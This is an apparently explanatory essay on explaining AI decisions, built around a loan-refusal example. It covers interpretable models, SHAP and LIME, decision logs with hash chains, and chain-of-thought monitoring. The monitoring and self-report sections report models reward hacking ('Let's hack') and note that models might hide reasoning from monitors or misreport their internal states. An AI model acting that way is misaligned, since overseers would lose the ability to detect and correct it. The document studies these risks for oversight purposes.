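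Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results. When data are limited, many different models usually fit almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. This is plausible, but Rudin presents it as a theory, and she chose her example applications as an advocate of interpretable models. Her examples justify trying an interpretable model first on tabular data. She proposes that regulators forbid black boxes for some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least require sellers of black boxes to report how well interpretable models perform.

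Models in the Rashomon set can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals, so another of them might have accepted our applicant. The lender's table is a faithful explanation of the refusal, but it does not justify using that table instead of a more favourable one.

An interpretable model can be longer than the scoring card. Rudin describes a lending model made up of many alternative grounds for refusal, each a short combination of facts. The list could run to hundreds, but an applicant who meets one ground needs to see only that one. For our applicant, "low income and recent default" would be a complete reason for the refusal.

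### Language and images

Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters much more for images and sound. A single pixel or point in a sound wave means little by itself, so a scoring card with a line for each pixel would be useless. She thinks some interpretability is still possible, and points to a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph, such as a clay-coloured sparrow's head or throat, with parts of training photographs. It adds up the similarities, each with its own weight, to reach a classification. It was about as accurate as the network it was adapted from. But a deep network still measures the similarities, so a person can see which parts were matched but not how their similarity was calculated.

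In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) replies that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Rudin wrote when an organisation could still choose between a black box and a readable model, and in Leonelli's view many fields no longer have that choice. He proposes using the language model only for reading and writing. In a claim for benefits, it would extract facts such as income, residency and employment status from the documents. A Bayesian network, which is a map of variables with explicit probabilities for how each depends on others, would then do the reasoning, and a claimant could challenge any link in the map. Leonelli calls the translation from text to variables the most uncertain part of the design. If the language model misreads a payslip, the Bayesian network may reason correctly from a false income, although it can send back facts that are inconsistent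 with each other.

In *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023) call for neural networks that are interpretable by design, so that users don't have to return to simpler models. They want explanations that arrive within seconds, reflect what the network did, suggest an action, make sense to people who aren't computer scientists, and stay consistent between similar cases. One of their designs, InterpretCC, selects which inputs, or groups of inputs, to use for a given case and passes only those to small "expert" networks, each trained on a single group. The explanation is the list of selected groups, which appears with the prediction.

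The experts never receive the other inputs, so the list cannot credit an input that was withheld from them. For our applicant, it might guarantee that age played no part in the experts' prediction. But the experts are neural networks, so the list would not show that low income and a default count for much more together than apart. Swamy and colleagues also acknowledge that some explanations suggest no action, such as a list of cell nucleus measurements in a breast cancer test. Their other design, I2MD, compares snapshots of a model taken during training to show which skills it has learned and when. This helps developers find and correct weaknesses, but it is too slow to explain a decision while someone waits.

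### How a language model writes its reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time. It passes the user's request and any text it has already produced through its layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

Suppose a lender counts a default as recent if it happened within the past year, and asks a language model to apply the rule. The model might write that the default dates from March 2025 and the application from June 2026, so fifteen months have passed. It then calculates every later token, including the decision, from text that contains the words "fifteen months". If somebody changed "fifteen" to "five" and let the model continue, it might refuse the loan. The written reasoning can therefore be part of what causes the answer. But the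 original dates are still in the model's input, and the decision may depend on those instead. Researchers test for this by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

Models often reason in writing when asked, but developers now also train "reasoning models" to do so at length. They reward these models mainly for correct final answers and mostly leave the reasoning ungraded. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) suggest that this makes the reasoning more informative. Training teaches a model to make its answers look helpful and harmless, but ungraded reasoning is under less pressure to look good and may include things the answer would leave out.

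### The working-memory argument

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, also argue that a model has to write down intermediate results to complete long tasks. Their argument is based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer's calculation runs from the bottom layer to the top. Later tokens can use intermediate results from earlier ones, but only in higher layers. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token, which then enters as new input.

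A model with 100 layers can perform at most 100 layers' worth of sequential steps without writing anything, however long its input is. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the chain of steps can be up to 1,000 times as long. The text acts as working memory, like the notes someone makes during long division. If a task needs a long enough chain, some of the information the model relies on must pass through the text.

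The architecture does not guarantee that people can read that information, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to write reasoning that people can understand because these models first learned from vast amounts of human text. This part of the argument depends on how developers train models, so it could stop being true.

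Models often reason in writing out of habit, even when a task doesn't require it. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, or wrote that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) added that models struggle to leave information out of their reasoning even when instructed to. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch such plans before the model carries them out. But this protection is weaker when the model writes out its reasoning only from habit than when the task requires it, because a model that can do without the text can also learn to leave things out of it.

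The argument from necessity barely applies to our loan applicant, because combining two facts takes so few steps that a language model could refuse the loan without writing out its reasoning. The argument applies better to an AI agent that spends hours planning and carrying out a task. Even then, Korbak and colleagues warn that the agent may write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and as models manage more steps within their layers, fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

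Training could also make the written reasoning harder to read or more misleading. If developers train heavily on final answers alone, the reasoning may drift away from ordinary English. If they reward reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to produce it regardless of what drives its answer. Rewarding answers that look good could have a similar effect, because the same parameters produce both the answers and the reasoning. Some researchers are building models that carry long chains of reasoning as numbers without writing them out, and the working-memory argument would not apply to these models. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring written reasoning in addition to using other safety methods, and ask developers to keep measuring how much it reveals.

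Others have taken up that request. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade the reasoning for legibility and coverage, meaning roughly whether a reader can follow it and whether it includes the steps that matter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers consider such measurements when deciding whether to release a model.

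### Reasoning, justifications and self-reports

Asking a language model why it refused a loan is different from reading the reasoning it wrote beforehand. By the time someone asks, the model has already made the decision, and nothing it writes now can have contributed to it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, express this in two equations:

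$$Y=f(X,U_Y)\qquad Z=g(X,Y,U_Z)$$

*X* is the application, *Y* the decision and *Z* the justification. The *U* terms are unobserved influences, such as a bias learned in training. The model generates its justification from both the application and the decision. If a hidden bias caused the refusal, the model can still output a respectable reason drawn from the application instead.

A model can also report on its own workings, for instance that it would have accepted the application without the default. Such a report can be true even if it played no part in the decision, and an investigator can check it by running the application again without the default. A true report might still be a lucky guess, because the model could have learned from its training text that lenders dislike defaults and be repeating this about itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reserves "introspection"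 for reports that are accurate and grounded, meaning that the model makes them because they are true.

### Training models to report on themselves

Without training, small language models are poor at reporting what influenced their answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions ending with a hint such as "Hint: A", then asked it to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. The hint changed the answer in about half of the cases, but the model predicted this in only 8.6% of them, and its full prediction was right 8.9% of the time. After training on examples, its full prediction was right 83.4% of the time. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, reached only 58.1%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence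 that a model has some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks.

The same pattern held for a harder question about the model's internals, namely what it would answer if someone replaced some of its intermediate values with those from another prompt. Training raised Qwen's score from 5.0% to 64.0%, and Llama reached 54.1%.

To produce the training examples, Li and colleagues ran Qwen with and without each hint and recorded what happened. The trained model learned to predict the results of these comparisons, which are the kind that post-hoc methods make. Asking the model a question is quicker than rerunning it many times, so this could save a lot of work. But it doesn't remove the need for outside tests, and Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings people must always check such reports against more rigorous methods.

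Training also changes the model. Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe another copy that stayed fixed, so it described the model as it was before training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its earlier behaviour and penalised it for drifting too far from that behaviour. It still drifted somewhat. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations and the model's explanation matched one of them, it usually matched the new one: 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements about Reddit posts, and 63% on whether to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

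Guo and colleagues also changed intermediate values inside the model. Changes that shifted its answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model uses some of the same calculation to produce its answer and its explanation. However, each model learned to explain only one kind of influence.

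A model may be able to detect an influence on its decision and still leave it out of its explanation. Cheah and colleagues inserted words into questions and checked whether the model's decision changed. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model attributes this to a wish to help. If "secretly" is inserted, the model might instead decide that Jordan wanted to take credit, and a faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy. After training on examples, models could predict fairly well whether an insertion had changed their decision, but their explanations still omitted the inserted words.

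Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the decision or left out one that had not. The correlation between an insertion's influence and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on questions the model had not trained on. If half the insertions had changed the decision and half the explanations had mentioned the insertion, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that about five in six explanations correctly mentioned or omitted it.

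*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes from studies like these that some failures of self-explanation may come from how developers train and question models, and may not be permanent. It also warns that a capable model might deliberately misreport its internal states when the stakes are high. So far the training has generalised unevenly. In Cheah and colleagues' experiments, models that learned to disclose the effect of random words mostly did not learn to disclose the effect of a user's stated opinion. Only Llama showed some transfer, and no model showed any in the other direction. A lender that trained a model to disclose when a stray phrase changed its decision could not assume that it would also disclose using an applicant's postcode.

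## The case for recording each run

Suppose our applicant contests the refusal six months later. By then the lender has retrained its model twice, the data supplier has corrected some of its records, and the loan officer who handled the case has left. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches all require the model that made the decision and the data it received. If the lender kept neither, its staff can only piece together an explanation from memory and the current model, already knowing which explanation would help the lender.

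A record made during the run is less open to hindsight, because nobody yet knows what they will have to defend. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) argues that institutions should explain decisions such as insurance appeals with a record of the reasoning "as it occurred" rather than an account written later. Seck criticizes the audit trails of general-purpose AI agents as reconstructions from prompts and outputs. A record of written reasoning may still miss what drove the decision, but without any record of the run, investigators have nothing to check an explanation against.

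### The algorithm, the code and the run

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three things people may mean when they say they understand a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. For our lender, functional transparency would mean knowing the four-row table, structural transparency would mean knowing how the program finds the applicant's row and compares the score with 0.50, and run transparency would mean knowing what happened when the program processed this application.

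Having one kind of transparency does not guarantee the others. Creel describes two software packages that cosmologists used to calculate the same model. The scientists knew the algorithm, but a team discovered coding errors in the packages only when it compared their results. Faults can also arise while a program runs. When scientists send telescopes up on balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data, so someone who understood the program perfectly could still be wrong about what it did on a particular flight. A network fault might turn "no default" into "default" on its way to the lender's model. The refusal would then be a mistake even though the table and the code were both correct.

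Creel says that LIME provides a kind of functional transparency, because it describes how the model behaves around one case, but that it adds no run transparency. LIME's output would correctly show that the default counted against our applicant, but not that the default appeared because of a transmission fault.

A run log provides only part of what Creel means by run transparency, which also covers how people collected the data. Tools that predict reoffending often use the number of prior arrests, and where police arrest people of one race more often for the same conduct, the predictions reflect that bias. The log would contain the number of arrests but nothing about the policing behind it.

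### A flight recorder for robots

Aircraft investigators have had records of individual flights since 1958, when flight data recorders were introduced for larger aircraft. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed a similar recorder for robots and other autonomous systems. It would continuously record sensor readings and relevant internal data. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that accountability would be impossible without knowing this.

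Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They call the recorder "ethical" because they think deploying a social robot, one designed to interact with people, without a recorder is irresponsible. The device stores sensor readings, the position the controller demanded of each motor, the position the motor reached, and the robot's decisions, ideally with reasons, all marked with the date and time. Comparing the demanded and actual positions lets an investigator tell a bad command from a motor's failure to carry out a good one. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

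Winfield gave an example of a runtime record in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021). A small wheeled robot stores its decision as a code, 2 for "turn left", with the angle, 40 degrees, and the reason, "avoid obstacle right". If a programmer wrote the robot's rules by hand, the rule that triggers the turn can also record the reason, so the recorded reason will match the actual one. A neural network that steers the robot has no such rule, so something else has to supply the reason, and the recorder will store it whether or not it is accurate. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expected a black box recorder to let investigators discover "exactly why" a robot made a wrong decision, but it was discussing robots with a separate module for ethical reasoning, whose internal states the recorder would store.

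The 2022 draft makes the decision field and every sensor and motor field optional, so a manufacturer could meet the standard with a recorder that left out most of what an investigator would want. The recorder also overwrites its oldest records when full. That is reasonable for a collision that people notice at once, but it would not suit a lender whose applicants may complain months later.

Investigators can combine a recorder's data with testimony. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with volunteers, one of whom wore a powered frame that supports the upper body. Other volunteers acted as investigators, using the recorder's data and interviews with the injured person and witnesses to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it happening again. Recorders can also capture what people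 did, which can matter as much as what the machine did. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), for example, describes a black box for automated cars that records the behaviour of the driving system and the driver.

### Evidence that the lender followed its own rule

Our lender could publish its four-row table and still leave the applicant suspicious. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that however open an organisation is about its rule, people can wonder whether it used that rule in their own case or whether an official singled them out. They lack proof of procedural regularity, which the paper defines as making decisions under an announced set of rules and applying them consistently in each case.

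Publishing the source code would not provide this proof. Most people cannot read code, and experts often struggle to predict what a program will do by inspecting it. With machine learning, the code shows only how the system was trained, not the rule it learned from the data. Full disclosure can also do harm, for instance by exposing applicants' finances or helping tax cheats avoid an audit. Kroll and colleagues therefore want developers to design systems that produce the evidence an overseer will need. They argue that the tools available during design are far more powerful than anything an organisation can add afterwards.

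This idea is more demanding than a flight recorder, because the organisation must prove something specific to people who may not trust it. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it still has a limit. A lender could prove that it applied the same table to everyone even if the table was unfair.

### What to put in the log

The record for a simple classifier can be a few lines long. A language-model agent needs a much longer one because it may take dozens of steps, choose them itself and consult sources its developers never listed. Suppose a second lender uses an agent that reads each application, looks up the applicant's credit history, checks the employer's website and recommends a decision. A useful log for each system would include the following.

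| | Loan classifier | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Time, application number, who submitted it | The same, and what that person had permission to see |
| Inputs | Low income, recent default, and the source of each | Full instructions, the application, attached documents |
| Versions | Model, threshold of 0.50, data-preparation code | Model, sampling settings, prompt template, available tools |
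| Retrieved documents | The supplier's credit record | Every record and web page, as it stood at the time |
| Tool calls | Usually none | Each call, what the agent sent and what came back |
| Written reasoning | None | All text generated before each action and the final answer |
| Policy checks | Whether the application was complete and eligible | Each check, the rule behind it, the evidence and the result |
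| Outputs | Score of 0.90, refusal | Recommendation, messages sent, other actions |
| Human interventions | Who reviewed the score, and any override | Approvals, corrections, overrides and stops |

Many developers would log a policy check only when it blocked something, but then an auditor cannot tell a check that passed from one that never ran. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system for small language models that records checks that pass as well as those that block something. The system decides whether to admit a request, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence for an answer, and whether to release the answer. For each decision, it records the component responsible, the policy that applied, the evidence consulted and the outcome. Zhou and colleagues contrast these records with model cards, which describe a model's general behaviour and limitations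 but not what happened in a particular interaction.

In Seck's system, a language model often chooses the next step, such as retrieving a document or challenging a provisional conclusion. The software logs the choice and the model's stated reason before it carries out the step, so both are on record even if the step fails or does damage. The software also logs every stage of a human review, from assignment to approval or rejection.

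### Why a prompt and an answer are not enough

An article published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, uses the term "transcript trap" for the mistaken belief that saving every prompt and answer creates an audit trail. In its example, an employee asks an internal AI assistant about executive pay, and the assistant answers accurately using data that the employee had no right to see. The transcript contains a sensible question and a correct answer, but it does not show what the assistant retrieved, whether the employee was authorised to see it, whether a policy check ran, or whether anyone bypassed a safeguard.

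The same gap would affect our applicant. Suppose the second lender's transcript contains only a request to assess the application and the answer "Refuse, because of a default in March". The answer gives a reason, but the transcript wouldn't reveal whether the default belonged to someone else with the same name. A fuller log would include the credit record the agent retrieved, with the other person's date of birth on it. The applicant could then point to the mismatch without knowing how language models work.

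ISACA's article says that this kind of audit does not require "full model interpretability", which is true of its own example. The fault was in who could see the data, so a log of permissions and retrievals is enough to find it. If the agent had retrieved the correct record but given it too much weight, the same log would show a normal run.

### Hash chains and what they can prove

A log is poor evidence if the organisation under investigation can secretly rewrite it. A common defence uses a hash function. SHA-256, a standard one, turns a text of any length into a 64-character code. Changing one digit of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to create another text with the same code.

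In a hash chain, each entry's code depends on the code before it. Seck gives the formula as

$$h_0=0^{64}\qquad h_i=\mathrm{SHA256}(h_{i-1}\,\|\,c_i)$$

Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is the content of entry *i*, *h<sub>i</sub>* is its code, and the two bars mean joining one text to the end of another. The chain starts from a string of 64 zeros.

Suppose entry 1 of the lender's log is the application, entry 2 is the score of 0.90, and entry 3 is the refusal letter. After the applicant complains, a manager inserts an entry for a human review between the score and the letter. The code stored with the letter was calculated from the code for the score, so it no longer matches the entry before it. Seck's software can recalculate the chain from the beginning and report the first broken link.

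A manager who controls the whole log can get round this by recalculating every later code. Deleting the last few entries is even easier, since the shorter chain is still valid. The lender can prevent both by sending the latest code to someone outside its control, such as a regulator, at the end of each day. Any later change to entries from that day or before would then give a code that differs from the regulator's copy. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposes using a public blockchain such as Ethereum to stop organisations from back-dating their records.

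An unbroken chain that matches an outside copy shows that nobody has altered the entries since the copy was made, but not that the entries were true. If the data supplier reports a default that never happened, the log will preserve the false report. If the software writes "reviewed by an officer" whenever an officer opens the file, the log will preserve that entry even if no review took place.

A match between the letter's codes and the log does not show that the log is complete. If the lender's software had never logged the score, the letter would have followed the application, and every code would still match. Some omissions are accidental. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) reports a simulation of 500 decisions by a warehouse robot in which 1% of the records went missing when writing timed out under heavy load. A simulation cannot establish how often real recorders fail,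 but they plausibly fail most when a robot is busiest, which may also be when accidents happen.

A developer can prevent some of these gaps by making the system finish writing each entry before it acts. But a full disk could then stop the whole system, which might be acceptable for a loan system but not for a robot in the path of a forklift truck. Winfield and Jirotka's recorder must never interfere with the robot, so it avoids this danger but allows gaps.

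Hashes can also help with the proof that Kroll and colleagues want. Before it decides any applications, the lender could publish a cryptographic commitment, which is a code calculated from its model and a long random number. The code reveals nothing useful about the model, but a court could later ask for the model and the random number, recalculate the code, and confirm that the lender has not substituted a different model. The court would have to run the model to confirm that it also produced our applicant's score. Kroll and colleagues also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish that a score came from the committed model without revealing the model.

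### Replay

Replay means running the stored model again on the logged inputs. An investigator would first run the logged version on our applicant's two facts, which should give 0.90 again. If the result differs, the log may be wrong, the lender may have kept the wrong version, or something outside the log, such as a hardware fault, may have affected the run.

The investigator can then rerun the stored model without the low income. It returns 0.40, so the lender would have approved the loan. The investigator has to compute the 0.40, but the log shows which model and inputs to start from. An investigator who started from today's credit record would get 0.30, because the supplier has since removed the default, and might conclude that the lender had ignored its own model.

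The lender can replay a decision only if it keeps everything that affected the score. A version number is useless if someone has deleted that version. The lender also needs the code that turned the application into "low income" and "recent default", because a small change to either definition could reverse the decision.

Agents are much harder to replay. The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Suppose the second lender's agent would recommend refusal in 70 out of 100 runs on the same application. If the logged run ended in refusal and a rerun ends in approval, both results may be genuine. For the step that sorts cases into categories, Seck reduces this problem by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Even then, different machines can round numbers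 slightly differently, which may change the choice between two almost equally probable tokens and therefore the text that every later token depends on.

The world outside the model changes as well. The employer's website may have listed the applicant as a member of staff when the agent checked it, and the employer may have taken the page down since. If the log includes a copy of the page, the investigator can give it to the agent. But an agent that receives altered inputs may visit pages that the log doesn't include. If it is told that the applicant has no default, for example, it might look up house prices instead of checking the employer's website. Some actions can't be repeated at all. If the agent emailed the employer during the original run and asks a new question in the rerun, the investigator has to invent a reply.

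Investigators can still run the agent many times in a simulated setting, with and without the default, and compare the results. If it refused in 70 of 100 runs with the default and 10 of 100 without it, the default clearly makes refusal more likely. But this shows how the agent tends to behave, and the logged run might have ended in refusal even without the default.

### Storage and privacy

Records for the four-row classifier need almost no storage. Robots need far more because they make decisions continuously. Temel estimates that a robot making ten decisions a second, with a full record of each, would produce 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day. Six months of records from 100,000 robots would take up more than 30 petabytes at the lower rate, or about 76 at the higher one. Temel thinks compression could reduce the total to between 2 and 5 petabytes, but has not tested this at scale.

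Temel also suggests keeping full detail for 24 hours, and after that only for decisions the system has flagged, with summaries of the rest. This should work for collisions but would work badly for a harm that emerges slowly, such as a lender's bias against one group, because each decision looks routine and the system would not have flagged it.

Privacy may be a harder problem than storage. The draft standard for robots has fields for sound clips and camera images, so a care robot with a full recorder would record inside someone's home. A lender's log collects incomes, debts and identity documents in one place. In ISACA's example, a log that included the retrieved documents would contain the executives' pay, so it would need access controls at least as strict as those on the original data.

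Deleting personal data is also awkward in a hash chain, because checking an entry's code requires its content. One solution is for the lender to keep the applicant's data elsewhere and put only a code computed from it in the chain. The lender can then erase the data without breaking any links. It must also include a random number when computing the code, and erase that number along with the data. Otherwise anyone could calculate the codes for all four combinations of low income and recent default, and see which one matched our applicant's.

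## Whether explanations inferred from outside inform and help their users

Post-hoc methods are attractive mainly because they work on any model. Günther and colleagues think this generality is also a flaw. They conjecture that if every decision a model makes has a useful post-hoc explanation, the model must already be simple, and they have proved a version of this for several popular methods.

### Ruling out other models

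Günther and colleagues compare what someone knows before and after receiving an explanation. Suppose we know that the lender uses a decision tree, which reaches a score through a series of yes-or-no questions, and that it gave our applicant 0.90. Many trees would give the applicant that score. When the lender explains the score, we can discard every tree that would have come with a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining trees form a less complex set than the original one.

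In symbols, let 𝓕 be the set of models we consider possible, *f* the lender's actual model, *x₀* our applicant and *E(f, x₀)* the explanation. Learning the score, and then the explanation, narrows the set twice:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: E(g,x_0)=E(f,x_0)\}$$

The explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$, where *Rₙ* is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of models can fit random noise:

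$$R_n(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i)$$

Suppose we pick *n* applicants at random and toss a coin for each, recording σ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. We then find the model in the set whose scores best match the tosses. *Rₙ* is how good this best match is on average. If a set can match almost any sequence of tosses, it contains models that behave in almost any way, so we learn very little about how the lender treats anybody else from knowing that its model belongs to the set.

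An explanation can rule out a few models and still not be informative. A decision tree's score stays flat and then jumps, so for nearly every applicant, a tiny change in income would make no difference. If the lender offers this as an explanation, it eliminates only the trees that jump at exactly that applicant's income, and the remaining set is as complex as before. An explanation can also be perfectly faithful but useless, such as "Your score was 0.90 because the model gave you 0.90", which rules out no models.

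### Where the popular methods fail

The proofs cover four kinds of explanation: gradients, anchors, and the SHAP and counterfactual explanations from the loan example. A gradient explanation lists how fast the score changes as each input changes slightly, and LIME approximates this. An anchor gives a rule that the applicant's case satisfies, such as "income below £20,000 and a default in the past year", and the proportion of cases satisfying that rule that get the same decision.

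| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | The slope is limited, and so is how quickly it changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with no exceptions | | The model is a tree of any depth |
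| Counterfactual found by a search | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited, or the score cannot change faster than a known rate |
| Nearest possible counterfactual | | The model is a tree of any depth or any continuous function |

The failures all occur because a sufficiently flexible model can behave one way for our applicant and quite differently for the next. We can change any model that matches the coin tosses in a tiny region around our applicant, so that its slope there agrees with the lender's explanation. The model still matches the tosses everywhere else, so we can't infer anything about other applicants from the slope.

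SHAP can fail, even though it seems safer because it averages the model's scores over much of the data. A deep enough tree can put each coin-toss applicant in a tiny compartment of its own and set its scores elsewhere to produce whatever shares the explanation requires. SHAP can also fail on simpler models when some combinations of inputs never occur, because it still uses the model's scores for those combinations.

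In the earlier counterfactual example, a bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted £45,000. If we assume nothing about the bank's model, it might refuse the same applicant at £46,000. If we know the score at £45,000 and the most it can change per pound, then incomes close enough to £45,000 must also be accepted. A guarantee that £45,000 was the nearest change that would work would instead tell us that the bank would refuse every application closer to the original. But the programs people use search for a nearby counterfactual and do not guarantee that it is the nearest.

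An explanation can therefore be informative even for a very complicated model, as long as it makes a true claim about a whole region of cases.

### Two loan models with the same shares

The lender's four-row table is much too simple for these theorems to apply, but it can illustrate the intuition behind them. Another lender's model might start from 0.10, add 0.35 for a low income and 0.45 for a recent default, and also refuse anyone scoring above 0.50.

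| Low income | Recent default | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10, accept | 0.10, accept |
| Yes | No | 0.30, accept | 0.45, accept |
| No | Yes | 0.40, accept | 0.55, refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 0.90, refuse | 0.90, refuse |

Both models give our applicant 0.90. The Shapley values, measured relative to an applicant with neither problem, are also the same for both models: 0.35 for the low income and 0.45 for the default. But if the applicant found a better-paid job and applied again, the first lender would approve the loan at 0.40 and the second would refuse it at 0.55. The applicant could not tell from the Shapley values which lender they were dealing with.

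From the shares, the starting score and the final score, a user can work out only that a default alone scores 0.10 more than a low income alone, not what either score is. The number of unknown averages grows quickly as models use more facts. With thirty facts, the thirty shares depend on more than a billion of them.

Lundberg and Lee measure the shares from the average applicant. If half of all applicants had each problem independently, this would separate the two models, because their average scores would be 0.425 and 0.50. But other models would still be indistinguishable from the first. One of them gives 0.90 to people with both problems, 0.15 to those with only a default, 0.05 to those with only a low income, and 0.60 to those with neither. It would refuse everyone with a clean record, yet produce the same average and the same shares for our applicant. We can rule it out from what we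 know about lenders, but not from the explanation.

### When methods disagree

Different post-hoc methods tend to give widely different results, and a single method's results can depend heavily on its settings. Günther and colleagues cite 2022 studies by Bordt and colleagues and by Krishna and colleagues for these findings.

A correct SHAP calculation can rank the same applicant's factors differently depending on who the other applicants are. When half of all applicants had a low income and half had a default, SHAP gave our applicant's default a share of 0.26 and the low income 0.21. If only a fifth of applicants have a low income, while half still have a default, the shares become 0.24 for the default and 0.34 for the low income. The model and the applicant are the same, but a low income is now less common, so it accounts for more of the difference between this applicant and the average.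 One lender could therefore name the default as the main reason for a refusal and another the low income, even though both use SHAP properly.

Such a disagreement doesn't prove that either answer is wrong, because each compares the applicant with a different group of people. But someone who receives only one explanation cannot see the choice of group behind it. A provider can influence the result, innocently or deliberately, and outsiders find it hard to audit explanations afterwards.

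Readers also cannot judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, acknowledge a 2018 study in which post-hoc methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained models.

### How far the theorems reach

Günther and colleagues argue that explanation methods work by probing the model on other cases, so even an explanation of one decision necessarily reflects the model's behaviour in those cases. This is their reply to the possible objection that our applicant only wants to understand one decision, not reconstruct the lender's model. The loan example supports them, because when our applicant asks why the lender refused, they largely want to know what would have happened with a higher income or without the default. Those outcomes are in other rows of the table.

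Still, the test seems too strict for some purposes. The explanation "You would have been accepted without the default" fails it if the lender's model could be a tree of any depth. But the explanation is true, and if the default belongs to someone else, correcting the record gets our applicant the loan. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as necessary for an explanation to be useful. That seems wrong in this case, though it seems right for the person who was told to aim for £45,000 and ended up earning £46,000.

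Developers debugging their own models are also better placed than the theorems suggest, because they can check an explanation against other evidence. The theorems still apply to them, since the proofs don't assume that anyone is trying to deceive, and collecting more explanations of an uninformative kind doesn't help. But when LIME highlighted "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, the classifier's poor accuracy on fresh web pages confirmed that something was wrong. Such a clue can save weeks of work, even though it guarantees nothing. A developer can conclude much less from the absence of a clue, since a 2022 study cited by Hatherley and colleagues found that post-hoc explanations may fail to reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation.

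The natural way to follow up a clue is to change the suspected input and run the model again. One run without the low income distinguishes the two lenders, because it returns either 0.40 or 0.55. This kind of intervention works well for testing a particular suspicion, but not for checking every possibility. For an applicant with thirty facts on file, changing each one separately takes 30 runs and changing every pair takes 435, but trying every combination is impractical.

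The lender could also supply more with each explanation. Günther and colleagues propose what they call a locally stable explanation, which comes with a distance *r* and a number δ. The provider asserts that for any two cases *x* and *y* within *r* of the applicant,

$$\|E(f,x)-E(f,y)\|\le\delta\,\|x-y\|$$

This guarantee means that the explanation changes only gradually between our applicant and similar people. Only when it is added does a gradient explanation become informative for every smooth model with a limited slope. For simple models, simpler additions would be enough. If LIME weights all four rows of the lender's table equally, it gives coefficients of 0.35 and 0.45 for both of our loan models. Its weighted sum matches every score of the second model exactly but misses every score of the first by 0.075. By publishing the size of these errors, a lender would warn the applicant that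 the two problems interact.

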